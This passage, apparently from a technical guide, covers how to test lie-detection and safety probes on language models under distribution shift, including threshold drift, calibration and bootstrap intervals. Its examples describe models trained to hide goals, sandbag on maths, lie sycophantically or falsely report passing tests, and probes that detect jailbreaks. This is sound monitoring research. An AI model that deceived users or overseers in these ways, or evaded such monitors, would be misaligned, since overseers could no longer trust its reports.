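Another possible cause is training on text that the monitored model did not write. To test this, Hopkins and colleagues, working in an Anthropic research programme, collected about 200,000 examples from their 12 settings. They asked a model each question neutrally and then again under pressure, for example by having it play a company's spokesperson. They treated a contradiction between the two answers as a possible lie. GPT-5 then reviewed the cases and changed about 25% of the labels.

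The detectors, Gemma 3 models fine-tuned to report whether they had lied, still generalised poorly to new types of lie. Combining several datasets did not improve transfer, and most of the gain from training came within the first 400 examples. Detectors transferred mostly to lies that superficially resembled their training data. A detector trained on models denying abilities they had could also recognise deliberately bad chess moves, but one trained on factual lies did not recognise lies told in role-play.

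Hopkins and colleagues suggest that a model may be unable to inspect why it gave an answer, that some supposed lies may be reflexes, and that pressure may change what the model believes. An inability to introspect would limit self-reports but not necessarily probes, whereas wrong labels would distort the results of both. Many of these lies were detectable from the text alone. Qwen3-235B reached an AUROC of 0.98–0.99 with only a simple prompt, so a probe had little room to improve on it.

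### What FIBS changed

In October 2026, Hollinsworth and colleagues released FIBS, a set of 163,016 transcripts in 28 families for training lie probes. They mostly avoided the problem of not knowing what a model believes by collecting falsehoods that are identifiable from the transcript, such as an assistant telling the user that a test passed after the tool output showed that it failed. These labels hold for any competent model, so researchers can use the same transcripts to train probes for many models.

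About 76% of the transcripts extend existing datasets with a follow-up question. After an honest or a false answer, the user asks something like "Did you answer accurately?", and the assistant replies "Yes" or "No". "Yes" is true after an honest answer and false after a lie, so a probe can't determine the label from either the reply or the earlier answer alone. Hollinsworth and colleagues also balanced the labels, controlled for length and the number of messages, and capped each family at 8,000 transcripts. They estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong. The estimate relies on Claude Fable 5's judgement, so it would miss any error Claude shares with the models that filtered the data.

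They tested the probes on seven types of model that Cooney and colleagues had trained, and one they had trained themselves. Each model denied having various hidden goals, some of which it did have. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight, 0.81 and 0.83 on the two models with a secret about the user's gender, and 0.63 on a model trained to do badly at maths. The median was 0.908, well above the earlier probes' 0.75, although the two teams selected their test responses differently.

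A much simpler method, comparing the probabilities that the model gave to an admission and a denial, had a median AUROC of 0.913, and the probes did not beat it.

Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the maths model may not believe it has a hidden goal when someone only asks about it. The AUROC rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the behaviour. The argument is plausible, but a tester should decide which labels count before seeing the scores. Otherwise, the tester could blame any miss on a wrong label.

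The best control for wording used two models that both denied having a particular hidden goal, which only one of them had. A probe separated their denials with an AUROC of 0.995. The wording did not reveal which denials were false, but the models had been fine-tuned differently, so the probe might have detected some other difference between them. Testing whether it also separates their denials of a goal that neither has would settle this.

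In tests on coding agents with hidden tasks, the probes kept improving as the training set grew from about 3,000 to 153,000 transcripts. Checkervarty, by contrast, found that more samples of the same kind soon stop helping. The results may differ because thousands of different source conversations are more varied than a few hundred samples from one prompt, and because some of the FIBS probes had millions of weights to fit. Each smaller training set drew equally on all 28 families, so the experiment measures the effect of quantity but not of breadth.

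### Narrow lies and artificial lies

Narrow training data is the clearer danger. Detectors trained on a few types of lie did well on those types but often failed on others, and adding two or three more types did not reliably fix this. Training on the 28 families in FIBS gave much better results, but Hollinsworth and colleagues also used larger probes that read several layers, and they asked follow-up questions at test time, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to variety. A developer can measure how much variety contributes by changing the number of families while keeping the number of transcripts fixed.

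Artificial training data now looks like less of an obstacle. FIBS is largely artificial and contains no text from most of the monitored models, yet its probes detected lies that those models generated themselves. The detectors of Hopkins and colleagues learned mainly from the models' own lies and generalised badly. This is not a controlled comparison, because FIBS used probes and Hopkins and colleagues used self-report. Still, a developer with a limited budget should probably spend it first on correct labels and on honest examples that share the lies' wording and setting, and only then on authentic text.

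Researchers designed prompts or training to produce nearly all the lies in these tests. The closest to a natural case is the false answers that models developed in China sometimes give to politically sensitive questions. The FIBS probes separated these from truthful answers with an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model but the smallest. But Hollinsworth and colleagues kept only answers that a judge had scored above 90 or below 10 out of 100 for falsehood, and the probes could have identified the false ones by their official phrasing. A harder test would include the answers in between, along with truthful answers that quote the official position.

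## Measuring how much performance is lost

Once the test data pass these checks, the tester runs the probe on them and compares the results with those on held-out data from the training distribution. The shift can change how the probe ranks examples, and it can also raise or lower the scores overall. The tester has to measure both changes because a new threshold corrects only the second.

### The transfer gap and the share kept

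The first measure to compute is the transfer gap:

gap = A_shift − A_train

Here A_train is the AUROC on held-out data from the training distribution and A_shift is the AUROC on the shifted data. A gap of −0.10 means that a random positive outranks a random negative 10 percentage points less often than before. That is a moderate loss for a probe that started at 0.95, but a probe that started at 0.60 has lost everything, because 0.5 is chance. The share of above-chance performance that the probe keeps allows for this:

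share kept = (A_shift − 0.5) / (A_train − 0.5)

In the medical study, Mishra and colleagues report that the probe's score fell from 0.776 to 0.561 on the MedMCQA exam, which means it kept 22% of its margin above 0.5. A probe whose score fell from 0.775 to 0.680 would keep 65%.

The share of AUROC above 0.5 that a predictor keeps under distribution shift is unstable when the original AUROC is close to 0.5. For example, a predictor that falls from 0.55 to 0.53 keeps only 60%. The share also makes losses near the top of the scale look small. A predictor that falls from 0.99 to 0.95 keeps 92%, but it now puts five times as many pairs in the wrong order.

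The measured loss also depends on how the tester labels the data. Stacey and colleagues used a score on which chance performance is 0, so the share kept is a simple ratio. With short answers, a probe trained only on other tasks kept 56% of its score when the correctness labels came from an automatic measure of factual consistency, and 71% when they came from a language model.

A probe can keep a large share of its performance under distribution shift and still not be worth using. When Stacey and colleagues left the test dataset out of training, their probe's score on short answers fell to 0.46, or 73% of the original. The probability that the model assigned to its own answer scored 0.57 without any training, so an operator would have done better to use that. On long answers this baseline was no better than chance, so the tester has to repeat the comparison for each kind of data. To rank many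 probes by robustness, testers can use effective robustness, a measure that Taori and colleagues devised for image classifiers. It accounts for the tendency of classifiers that do better on the original data to do better on shifted data too.

### Is the new dataset simply harder?

A negative transfer gap may mean that the probe's direction no longer fits, or that the new inputs are harder for any probe. To find out, the tester trains a probe of the same kind on part of the shifted data and tests it on the rest. Its AUROC, A_refit, is the refit ceiling, and it splits the drop into two parts:

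A_train − A_shift = (A_train − A_refit) + (A_refit − A_shift)

The first bracket is the loss from harder data, and the second is the loss from failed transfer. Mishra and colleagues' results can be split this way because they trained a probe on each writing style as well as on textbook questions, where the AUROC was 0.780.

| Style | Transferred probe | Refit ceiling | Loss from harder data | Loss from failed transfer |
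|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | 0.728 | 0.790 | −0.010 | 0.062 |
| Colloquial | 0.696 | 0.730 | 0.050 | 0.034 |
| Clinical note | 0.631 | 0.684 | 0.096 | 0.053 |

The drop on clinical notes is nearly three times the drop on patient questions. Training on clinical notes recovers only about a third of the drop on notes, while training on patient questions recovers all of the drop on questions, so the two styles lose about the same amount from failed transfer. These figures are somewhat uncertain because the researchers used the test questions to choose the best layer for each cell.

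The refit ceiling can be too low if the tester has few labelled examples or many of the labels are wrong. It can also be too high if the refit probe learns to recognise which collection each item came from. The loss attributed to failed transfer will then include performance the refit probe gained from this shortcut, which nobody wanted the original probe to learn.

### When the threshold stops working

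All these measures use AUROC, so they can't show whether the old threshold still works. Suppose a probe's scores are normally distributed for each type of request, with a mean of 0 for harmless requests, a mean of 2 for harmful ones, and a standard deviation of 1 for both. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of the harmless requests. The table shows what happens if a shift moves every score by the same amount and the threshold stays at 2.33.

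| Change in every score | AUROC | Harmless requests flagged | Harmful requests caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | 1.0% | 37% |
| 0.5 higher | 0.92 | 3.4% | 57% |
| 0.5 lower | 0.92 | 0.2% | 20% |

The stricter the threshold, the larger the relative change in the false positive rate. The same rise of 0.5 multiplies a 5% false positive rate by 2.5 and a 0.1% rate by 4.8.

Threshold drift of this kind happens in practice. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) kept the prompts, the probe and the threshold fixed and replaced the language model with a related or newer version. This changes the model rather than the input, but the effect on a threshold is the same. When they moved a probe from the base version of Mistral-7B to the instruction-tuned version, its false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while its AUROC fell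 by only 0.006. When they moved another probe from one instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B to the next, the share of harmful prompts it caught fell from 74% to 37%, while its AUROC fell by 0.004.

Shire and Kim measure drift as the new false positive rate divided by the old one, and count a threshold as damaged if the rate at least doubles or falls by at least half. By that standard, the threshold was damaged in 11 of their 18 main comparisons. A rule based on AUROC from earlier work flagged none of the 18.

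A change of input can do the same. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to recognise jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get a model to break its rules. They set each probe's threshold to flag 5% of the prompts in Dolly, a curated collection of ordinary instructions, then applied it to harmless prompts from ToxicChat and WildChat, two collections of real user messages. They also set a new threshold on ToxicChat and compared how many jailbreaks the old and new thresholds caught, averaged over 12 types of jailbreak.

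| Model | ToxicChat flagged | WildChat flagged | Jailbreaks caught, Dolly threshold | Jailbreaks caught, ToxicChat threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 19.8% | 23.2% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3 | 12.4% | 17.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% |
| Mistral | 16.6% | 25.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% |
| Vicuna | 16.4% | 15.2% | 76.5% | 40.3% |

The thresholds came from only 200 Dolly prompts, so a real rate of up to about 9% would not be surprising even without a shift, but all eight rates are higher. The probes' training data also included Dolly prompts, which probably gave that collection unusually low scores. It is therefore better to set a threshold on data from a collection that was not used for training.

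The last two columns show why a true positive rate means little without the false positive rate in real use. The Vicuna probe seemed to catch three quarters of the jailbreaks only because its threshold also flagged about one in six harmless messages.

The tester should record three results for each dataset: the false positive and true positive rates at the old threshold, and the true positive rate after resetting the threshold to give the intended false positive rate. The difference between this last rate and the original true positive rate is the loss that a new threshold can't recover. In the normal-distribution example there is no such loss, because a threshold of 2.83 restores both the 1% false positive rate and the 37% true positive rate.

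Re-setting the threshold requires only harmless inputs from the new distribution, so a developer can do it before finding any real positives. In nine comparisons, Shire and Kim re-set it on 1,000 harmless prompts and brought the false positive rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target.

With only a few hundred harmless inputs, a tester can't measure a rate of 1% well by counting flags, but can still estimate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the scores. If the scores are roughly normal, the drift at threshold T is about

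drift ≈ [1 − Φ((T − μ_new)/σ_new)] / [1 − Φ((T − μ_old)/σ_old)]

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. Tested across many layers, this estimate flagged 92% of the damaged thresholds in Shire and Kim's first group of updates and cleared 90% of the others. It is useful as a warning, but real scores often have more extreme values than a normal distribution, so a developer should follow it with an actual count.

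### When positives are rare

As the example of label shift showed, flags become less reliable when positives are rare, even if the error rates stay the same. Precision is the share of flags that are right:

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

Here π is the share of inputs that are positive, TPR is the true positive rate and FPR is the false positive rate. The high-stakes probe of McKenzie and colleagues has a TPR of 43% and an FPR of 1%. On a balanced test (π = 0.5), about 98% of its flags would be right. If one conversation in 1,000 is high-stakes (π = 0.001), a million conversations contain 1,000 positives. The probe catches 430 of these but also flags 9,990 of the other conversations, so about 4% of its flags are right.

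For half the flags to be correct at that rate, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.043%. Anyone planning a monitor can do this calculation before collecting data to find how strict a threshold they need to test.

A test set made up mostly of positives gives misleadingly high precision. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), which tests detectors of failures by AI agents, precision was 0.97–0.99 because 144 of the 165 runs were failures. The paper warns that most flags would be false at realistic failure rates, and recommends choosing the threshold by how many alerts a team can handle.

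The area under the precision–recall curve has the same weakness. A random ranking's score equals the share of positives in the dataset, as *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026) notes in a study of robot control. A score of 0.5 is therefore chance on a balanced dataset but excellent when one input in 1,000 is positive. A difference in scores between two datasets may reflect only their different shares of positives.

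Low precision matters less if a flag only triggers a second check. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that a false positive rate of 20–40% could then be acceptable, because their probe catches far more positives at those rates. At 30%, however, the second monitor still has to process nearly a third of all traffic, so the probe saves at most about 70% of the cost of running that monitor on everything.

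The tester also has to decide whether to count false alarms per call or per task. An agent may call a model many times during a task, and a single flag may be enough to stop the task. If the probe has a false positive rate p on each call and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n calls is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Gao (2026) notes in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that a 5% rate per call becomes 40% over ten calls. If the errors tend to occur together, the rate per task is lower, but the tester can't calculate it from the rate per call alone. The test should count false alarms per task if operators will act on whole tasks.

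### Calibration error

A monitor that only compares scores with a threshold doesn't need them to be accurate probabilities. Accuracy matters when a reviewer reads 0.9 as "nine chances in ten", or when software combines the score with other evidence. The formula for expected calibration error, which the medical study used, is:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |y_b − s_b|

Here n_b is the number of inputs in score band b, N is the total number of inputs, y_b is the share of positives in the band, and s_b is the band's average score.

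A probe can have a low calibration error without being useful. For example, one that gives every input a score of 0.5 on a balanced test has an error of zero. On small tests, random variation within each band adds to the error. Mishra and colleagues measured the error of each recalibrated probe on 100 answers in ten bands. If the answers were spread evenly over the bands, even a perfectly calibrated probe would have an expected error of about 0.10. Their mean of 0.086 on textbook questions after recalibration may therefore be about as low as they could expect from a test this size, and their standard of 0.05 was very hard to meet.

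Platt scaling replaces a raw score z with σ(a × z + c), where σ is the sigmoid function. The tester fits a and c on labelled examples from the new distribution. As long as a is positive, the order of the scores stays the same, so recalibration can't improve the AUROC or the trade-off between false positives and misses.

Recalibration on a balanced test gives the wrong probabilities when positives are rare. A score of 0.9 corresponds to odds of 9 to 1 on a balanced test. If only one input in 1,000 is positive, multiplying those odds by 1/999 gives a probability of about 0.9%. This correction assumes that positives and negatives otherwise look the same as in the test.

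A single calibration figure can also hide differences between datasets. The high-stakes probe mostly gave lower scores than GPT-4o's labels justified, and McKenzie and colleagues found the poorest calibration on the mental health posts and the small MTS-Dialog set. When they built a system to pass uncertain cases to a larger model, they chose the cases closest to the median score instead of those closest to 0.5. That choice depends only on the ranking of the scores, so poor calibration doesn't affect it.

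### Uncertainty intervals

Each of these results needs an interval that shows how much it might change with another sample of the same kind. The bootstrap gives one for almost any measure. For a test with several versions of each question, it works as follows:

1. Draw questions at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original test. Some will appear twice and some not at all.
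2. Include every version of each question drawn, with its right and wrong answers.
3. Recompute the measure.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times or more, and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the 95% interval.

Step 2 matters because versions of the same question tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose a test has 100 questions in eight versions each, and the correlation between results on two versions of the same question is 0.5. The 800 results then carry about as much information as 178 independent ones (800/(1 + 7 × 0.5)). Drawing the 800 results individually would make the interval less than half as wide as it should be. The same problem arises with messages from one person, turns in one conversation or steps in one robot's attempt at a task.

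When the tester has altered real items, each draw should keep the original and altered versions together, and the tester should compute the gap in each draw. Suppose two AUROCs differ by 0.06 and each has a standard error of 0.03. If they came from unrelated items, the margin of error on the difference would be 0.083, so the gap could be due to chance. If they came from matched items and had a correlation of 0.7, the margin would be 0.046, and chance would be an unlikely explanation.

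Checking whether two separate intervals overlap loses the advantage of pairing. For Llama-3-8B, Mishra and colleagues report intervals of 0.74–0.86 on textbook questions and 0.67–0.79 on patient questions. They point out that the overlap between these intervals doesn't show that the probe does equally well on both styles. Because both styles used the same 100 questions, a paired interval would have given a clearer answer.

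This kind of interval accounts only for the random sampling of items from the sources in the test, so it doesn't measure how well the probe would perform on a source outside the test.

The bootstrap also fails when a test finds no false positives, because every resample then contains none as well, and the interval runs from 0 to 0. A direct calculation works better. If the real rate is α, the chance of seeing no false positives in m independent cases is (1 − α)ᵐ. For that chance to be at most 5%, m has to be at least

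m = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − α)

| To support a rate below | Harmless cases needed with no false positives |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Dividing 3 by the target false positive rate gives the approximate number of cases needed if there are no false positives. A single false positive raises the last requirement to about 4,700 cases. The precision example above, with its target of 0.043%, would need about 7,000 cases even with no false positives.

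Gao uses the same formula to decide whether there is enough data to set a threshold. One benchmark of web-browsing agents had only 23 independent harmless cases, too few to support even a 10% false positive rate, so the method set no threshold. A less careful procedure would have set the threshold above all 23 scores, and the resulting false positive rate of zero could have been reported as a success.

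The threshold is also an estimate. If a developer aims for a 1% false positive rate by choosing a threshold that flags ten of 1,000 harmless scores, the real rate will exceed 1% about half the time. By Gao's method, a developer who wants 95% confidence that the real rate is at most 1% should flag only scores above the fifth highest, which catches fewer positives. Shire and Kim repeated each measurement 1,000 times, using different harmless prompts to set the threshold. For the Mistral-7B probe with the largest drift, the false positive rate rose by a factor of 17 on average, but the factor ranged from 10 to 33 in the middle 95% of repeats.

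### Combining several datasets

The way a tester combines results from many datasets can change the conclusion. A simple average, which gives every dataset equal weight, is easy to reproduce, but it depends on which datasets happened to be available. It can also hide a near-complete failure. The linear probe of Tehabsim and colleagues on Llama-2 caught 70.5% of jailbreaks on average at the 5% threshold, but only 0.2% of one type, even though its AUROC on that type was 0.88. Similarly, McKenzie and colleagues' probe had a low true positive rate at 1% false positives on every dataset except the medical reports.

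Reporting the result on the worst dataset exposes such failures, but small datasets often come last by chance. If a probe's true detection rate were 70% on each of 12 datasets with 19 positives each, the lowest of the 12 measured rates would be about 53% on average. One of the jailbreak types had only 19 prompts. Testers should therefore report a confidence interval for the worst result and, if it is wide, collect more data of that kind before drawing a conclusion.

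A deployment-weighted average multiplies each result by the share of real traffic that the dataset represents:

weighted rate = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ

Here the weights add up to 1. For a false positive rate, w is the dataset's share of harmless traffic, and for a true positive rate, w is its share of positives. The Llama-2 probe would catch about 76% of jailbreaks if the type it missed made up 1% of them, and 39% if that type made up half. If the weights are right, this average is the best forecast of the rate an operator will see. A tester who doesn't know the weights should publish the average for several plausible sets. In the weighted error of Kramár and colleagues, the weights reflect how much each type of error matters rather than how often each kind of input occurs.

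The tester should first report real and synthetic results separately, because a pooled result depends on how many synthetic items the tester chose to generate. Suppose a probe flags 0.5% of 4,000 generated harmless requests and 3% of 1,000 real ones. The pooled false alarm rate is 1%, which may meet the target, but the rate for real users is three times as high.

Pooling can distort an AUROC even more, because it compares positives from one source with negatives from another. Suppose a synthetic dataset has 90% positives and a real dataset of the same size has 10%. The probe ranks texts at random within each dataset but scores every synthetic text higher than every real one. Its AUROC is then 0.5 on each dataset and 0.90 on the pool, although it has learned only to recognise synthetic text. AUROCs should therefore be computed within each dataset and then averaged.

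### An example results table

The table shows how a tester might report results for an invented probe with the normally distributed scores used above. Each dataset has 500 dangerous and 3,000 harmless requests. The old threshold flagged 1% of harmless requests in the training distribution. The last column shows the share of dangerous requests caught after resetting the threshold for each dataset to flag 1% of its harmless requests.

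| Test data | AUROC (95% interval) | Share kept | Refit ceiling | Harmless flagged, old threshold | Dangerous caught, old threshold | Dangerous caught, new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training distribution, held out | 0.92 ± 0.01 | – | – | 1.0% | 37% | – |
| Real requests | 0.92 ± 0.01 | 100% | 0.93 | 3.4% | 57% | 37% |
| Real requests inside long documents | 0.80 ± 0.02 | 72% | 0.91 | 1.0% | 13% | 13% |
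| Generated requests in a regional dialect | 0.80 ± 0.02 | 72% | 0.81 | 0.2% | 5% | 13% |
| Handwritten requests with alarming words | 0.64 ± 0.03 | 33% | 0.90 | 20% | 37% | 3% |

The probe has the same AUROC on the long documents and the dialect, but the two need different remedies. Training on long documents could recover most of the loss on them, because a refit probe reaches 0.91. Training on the dialect would help little, because a refit probe reaches only 0.81, but a new threshold would raise the share of dangerous requests caught from 5% to 13%. For the requests with alarming words, a new threshold would remove most false alarms but also nearly all correct flags.

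On real requests, the probe ranks dangerous requests above harmless ones as well as it did in training, and only the threshold is wrong. If one real request in 1,000 is dangerous, the old threshold produces about 34,000 flags per million requests, and fewer than 2% of them are correct. Choosing a new threshold cuts the flags to about 10,000, of which nearly 4% are correct, but the probe then misses 63% of the dangerous requests instead of 43%.

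## Predicting and explaining a loss of performance

Every measure of performance loss described so far requires labelled examples from the new distribution. A developer about to launch a product in another country may have plenty of text from there but no labels. If the loss grew steadily with the distance between the new inputs and the probe's training data, the developer could forecast it without labels.

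### Does distance predict the loss?

Perplexity is one of the easiest distances to compute. For a text of N tokens u₁, …, u_N, it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σᵢ log P(uᵢ | u₁, …, uᵢ₋₁))

where P is the probability that a language model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. Text that the model predicts badly has a high perplexity.

Haller and colleagues used perplexity to estimate how far their altered statements were from a language model's training text. They checked the estimate on OLMo, a model whose training text is public, and found that statements with higher perplexity contained word sequences that were rarer in that text. The probes' AUROC fell roughly in proportion as typos, stray punctuation and scrambled word order raised the perplexity. Translation into French and Spanish was an exception, since it sharply lowered the AUROC but left the perplexity about the same.

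The rate of decline also depended on the model. The standardised slope of AUROC against perplexity was −0.07 for Gemma-3 4B and −1.53 for Llama 3.1 70B, so a rise in perplexity that has little effect on a probe for one model could severely degrade a probe for another. These slopes come from probes refitted after every alteration, and AUROC might fall faster with a frozen probe.

Another problem with perplexity is that it compares a text with the language model's training data, when the comparison that matters for a probe is with the probe's own training data. A probe trained only on text messages may fail on textbooks, even though textbooks have a low perplexity.

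The proxy A-distance compares the two datasets directly. The tester labels every training input 0 and every new input 1, whatever the probe is meant to detect, and trains a classifier to tell the two sets apart. If the classifier's error on held-out items is e, the distance is

d = 2(1 − 2e)

The distance is 0 when the classifier can only guess, which gives an error of 0.5, and reaches its maximum of 2 when the classifier makes no mistakes.

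This distance is nearly always close to 2 when computed on activations. A vector of 4,000 numbers can contain many slight traces of length, formatting and topic, which a linear classifier can combine to classify almost without error. An error of 1% gives a distance of 1.96 and an error of 0.1% gives 1.996, so mild and severe shifts give almost the same distance. Using a few simple features of the text instead avoids this saturation, but then the distance covers only those features.

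Even a distance that didn't saturate would include differences that don't affect the probe. Suppose the new activations equal the old ones plus a fixed vector perpendicular to the probe's weights. If that vector is long enough, the A-distance is 2, but every probe score is unchanged. Conversely, in the game described in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, the prompts for allies and rivals differed by only one word, and that word was enough to reverse the probe's ranking almost perfectly.

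The medical study by Mishra and colleagues gives a less artificial example. Of the outside datasets they tested, the real patients' questions were the furthest from the training data on every surface measure. Yet the probes did better on those questions (mean AUROC 0.63) than on the MedMCQA exam (0.56).

How varied the training data is can matter more than how close it is to the test data. Stacey and colleagues trained probes on 1,800 examples each time, taken from increasingly distant sources. The table shows how well the probes ranked short answers by reliability, on the scale where 0 is chance and 1 is ideal.

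| Source of the training data | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| The test dataset's own training set | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| A mix of datasets, excluding the test dataset | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| One other dataset for the same task | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Several datasets for a different task | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| One dataset for a different task | 0.32 | 0.21 |

Several datasets for the wrong task did better than one dataset for the right task. Each result comes from a single training run. The difference for Llama could be due to chance, but the difference for Gemma is large enough that chance is unlikely to explain it.

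Distance can still help an operator decide when to stop relying on a probe. Stacey and colleagues built a system that combines the probe's score with the probability the model gave its own answer, weighting the two by how far the input's activations are from the training activations. The closest inputs get an equal mix, and inputs further away than the median training example get only the model's probability.

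Knowing that an input is far from the training data is useful only if another predictor works better there. On Llama's short answers, the combination scored 0.61 when the training mix excluded the test dataset, compared with 0.46 for the probe and 0.57 for the model's probability. In the three more distant settings, it scored 0.57, the same as the probability alone. On long answers, where the model's probability was no better than chance, the combination lowered the score on the training distribution from 0.32 to 0.20.

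### Comparing the probes instead of the texts

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) predicted transfer much more accurately by comparing the directions of two probes, one trained on the old data and one on the new. They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B using five kinds of true and false statements (definitions, everyday facts, logic, fiction and ethics) and several collections of staged lies, then tested every probe on every dataset.

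The usual way to compare two directions a and b is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. It gives equal importance to all 8,192 numbers in Llama's activation vectors. But the activations vary mainly along fewer than 200 directions, and weights along the others hardly affect a probe's scores. The Mahalanobis cosine similarity allows for this:

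cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / (√(aᵀΣa) × √(bᵀΣb))

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations in the test data, which describes how much each number varies and which numbers vary together. The Mahalanobis cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on that data. For example, suppose activations consisted of two uncorrelated numbers with variances of 100 and 0.01, and two probes had the weights (1, 3) and (1, −3). The probes would rank almost all inputs alike because the second number barely varies. Their Mahalanobis cosine would be 0.998, while their ordinary cosine would be −0.8, which wrongly suggests that they disagree.

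Across all pairs of datasets, this similarity predicted the AUROC after transfer with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine. An R² of 1 would mean that every pair lay exactly on a straight line. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, repeated the comparison with other models and layers, and with datasets on gender and general language tasks. This similarity's R² was at least 0.93 every time, while the ordinary cosine's fell as low as 0.06.

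They also proved why the relationship is so close. Let s be the gap between the mean scores of positives and negatives on the new data, measured in standard deviations. If the scores are normally distributed and the classes are balanced, then

AUROC = Φ(s/√2)

similarity ≈ s/√(4 + s²)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The second formula assumes that the probe trained on the new data separates the classes very widely.

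| Gap s | AUROC | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.83 |

Both quantities level off at similar rates as the gap grows, so plotting one against the other gives nearly a straight line.

The proof also makes the result less impressive as a forecast. The expression s/√(4 + s²) is the standard formula for the correlation between a probe's scores and the labels. In every dataset, the probe trained on the new data separated its own training examples by at least 22 standard deviations, so its scores were almost perfectly correlated with the labels. The similarity and the AUROC therefore measure almost the same thing, which is how closely the old probe's scores follow the new labels. A gap of 22 standard deviations probably comes from fitting thousands of weights to too few examples, since a gap of only 4.4 is enough for an AUROC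 of 0.999 on fresh data.

Anyone with enough labelled data to train the second probe can test the first one directly. Fifty positives and fifty negatives are enough to measure an AUROC near 0.8 to within about 0.09. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte acknowledge the need for labels and suggest finding the second direction with a method that doesn't use any, but they didn't test this. For now, the similarity is better for explaining a drop than for forecasting one. If the similarity is low and the second probe performs well, the information is there, but in a direction the first probe doesn't use.

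The R² of this relationship fell to 0.79 when the second direction was the difference between the class means, and to 0.84 in simulations that combined datasets with very different shares of positive examples.

### An order for finding the cause

A tester who finds a drop can work through six steps.

| Step | What the tester changes | What it means if performance recovers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The labels, where they are wrong | The answer key was at fault |
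| 2 | The threshold | The scores moved but kept their order |
| 3 | The probe, by training a new one on the new data | The activations contain the information, but the old probe misses it |
| 4 | The training data, by combining old and new | One direction works for both, and the old data were too narrow to find it |
| 5 | The layer or the tokens that the probe reads | The direction carries over better elsewhere in the model |
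| 6 | The measure of success | The size of the drop depends on how the test defines a right answer |

The first two steps take little effort, and wrong labels would invalidate all the later ones. Changing the layer or metric comes last because there are so many options. A tester who tries enough of them will by chance find one that makes the drop look smaller, so any apparent solution needs to be confirmed on another dataset.

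### Labels, threshold and a new probe

For example, in the truthfulness study, probes trained on any one of the five kinds of statement transferred well to the others, but had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on two kinds of lie.

The first was sycophantic lying. Ying and colleagues asked Llama science questions, then asked them again after introducing the user as an expert who favoured a particular answer. They counted a response as a lie if Llama switched to the user's answer. But a model may switch because the expert has persuaded it, which would make the label wrong. They repeated the analysis using only questions that Llama had first answered correctly, and the result was much the same. Persuasion is therefore less likely but still possible, particularly as Llama switched less often when it had been confident of its first answer.

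In the other failed test, called expectation-inverted lying, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest. The user then expects false statements, so the labels count true statements as lies. A perfect detector of false statements would have an AUROC of 0 on these labels. A developer who wants to catch false statements should reverse the labels, which changes the probes' AUROC from 0.55 to 0.45. Both scores are close to chance, so the labels don't explain this failure.

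A new threshold also can't fix an AUROC of 0.55, so the next step is to train a new probe. Probes trained and tested on the same kind of lie scored above 0.95, so the activations did contain the information. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* reports a similar pattern on ten deception datasets. A standard probe had a mean AUROC of 0.689, while probes trained separately on each dataset reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten.

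The data for the new probe must include the kind of case on which the old one failed. *The Truth Was Never Gone* shows that results can be misleading when such cases are left out. It tested 14 versions of the instruction to deceive rivals on Llama-3.1-8B and trained a new probe for each version, using only conversations with allies. The new probes' AUROC on rivals ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, as if some wordings had changed how the model represented the truth. But a single probe, trained on one reference wording and then frozen, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on the same conversations. Where the two differed most, the new probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986, although both had classified every held-out ally conversation correctly.

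### Training on old and new data together

When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all their datasets, it did about as well on each as the best probe trained on a single dataset. The probes of Stacey and colleagues worked on each distribution separately but transferred badly, which left open whether one direction could work across distributions. The result from Ying and colleagues helps answer this. For truthfulness at least, one direction works across all their datasets, and training on narrow data had failed to find it.

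Ying and colleagues warn that even a probe trained on many kinds of lie may miss a new kind. A vector of 8,192 numbers has room for many narrow directions, and a probe trained on everything may just add them together. They found narrow directions that classified one kind of statement accurately and others hardly better than chance. They also added various directions to Llama-3.1-8B's internal computation while the model compared right and wrong answers. Most of the narrow directions made the right answers more likely relative to the wrong ones, while the general direction made them less likely. The effects were small, but they suggest that the model may not use the general direction. To estimate the risk that a probe will miss a new kind of lie, a developer should leave out one kind at a time, train on the rest and test on the one left out.

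Probes trained on factual statements did poorly on sycophantic lies partly because the models had been trained as assistants. Their AUROC on these lies was 0.74 for the base versions of Llama 70B and 8B, but 0.62 and 0.59 for the assistant versions.

### A different layer or different tokens

Choices that make no visible difference on the training distribution can matter a lot on other distributions. Stacey and colleagues compared layers and tokens on two models, using the same scale as before.

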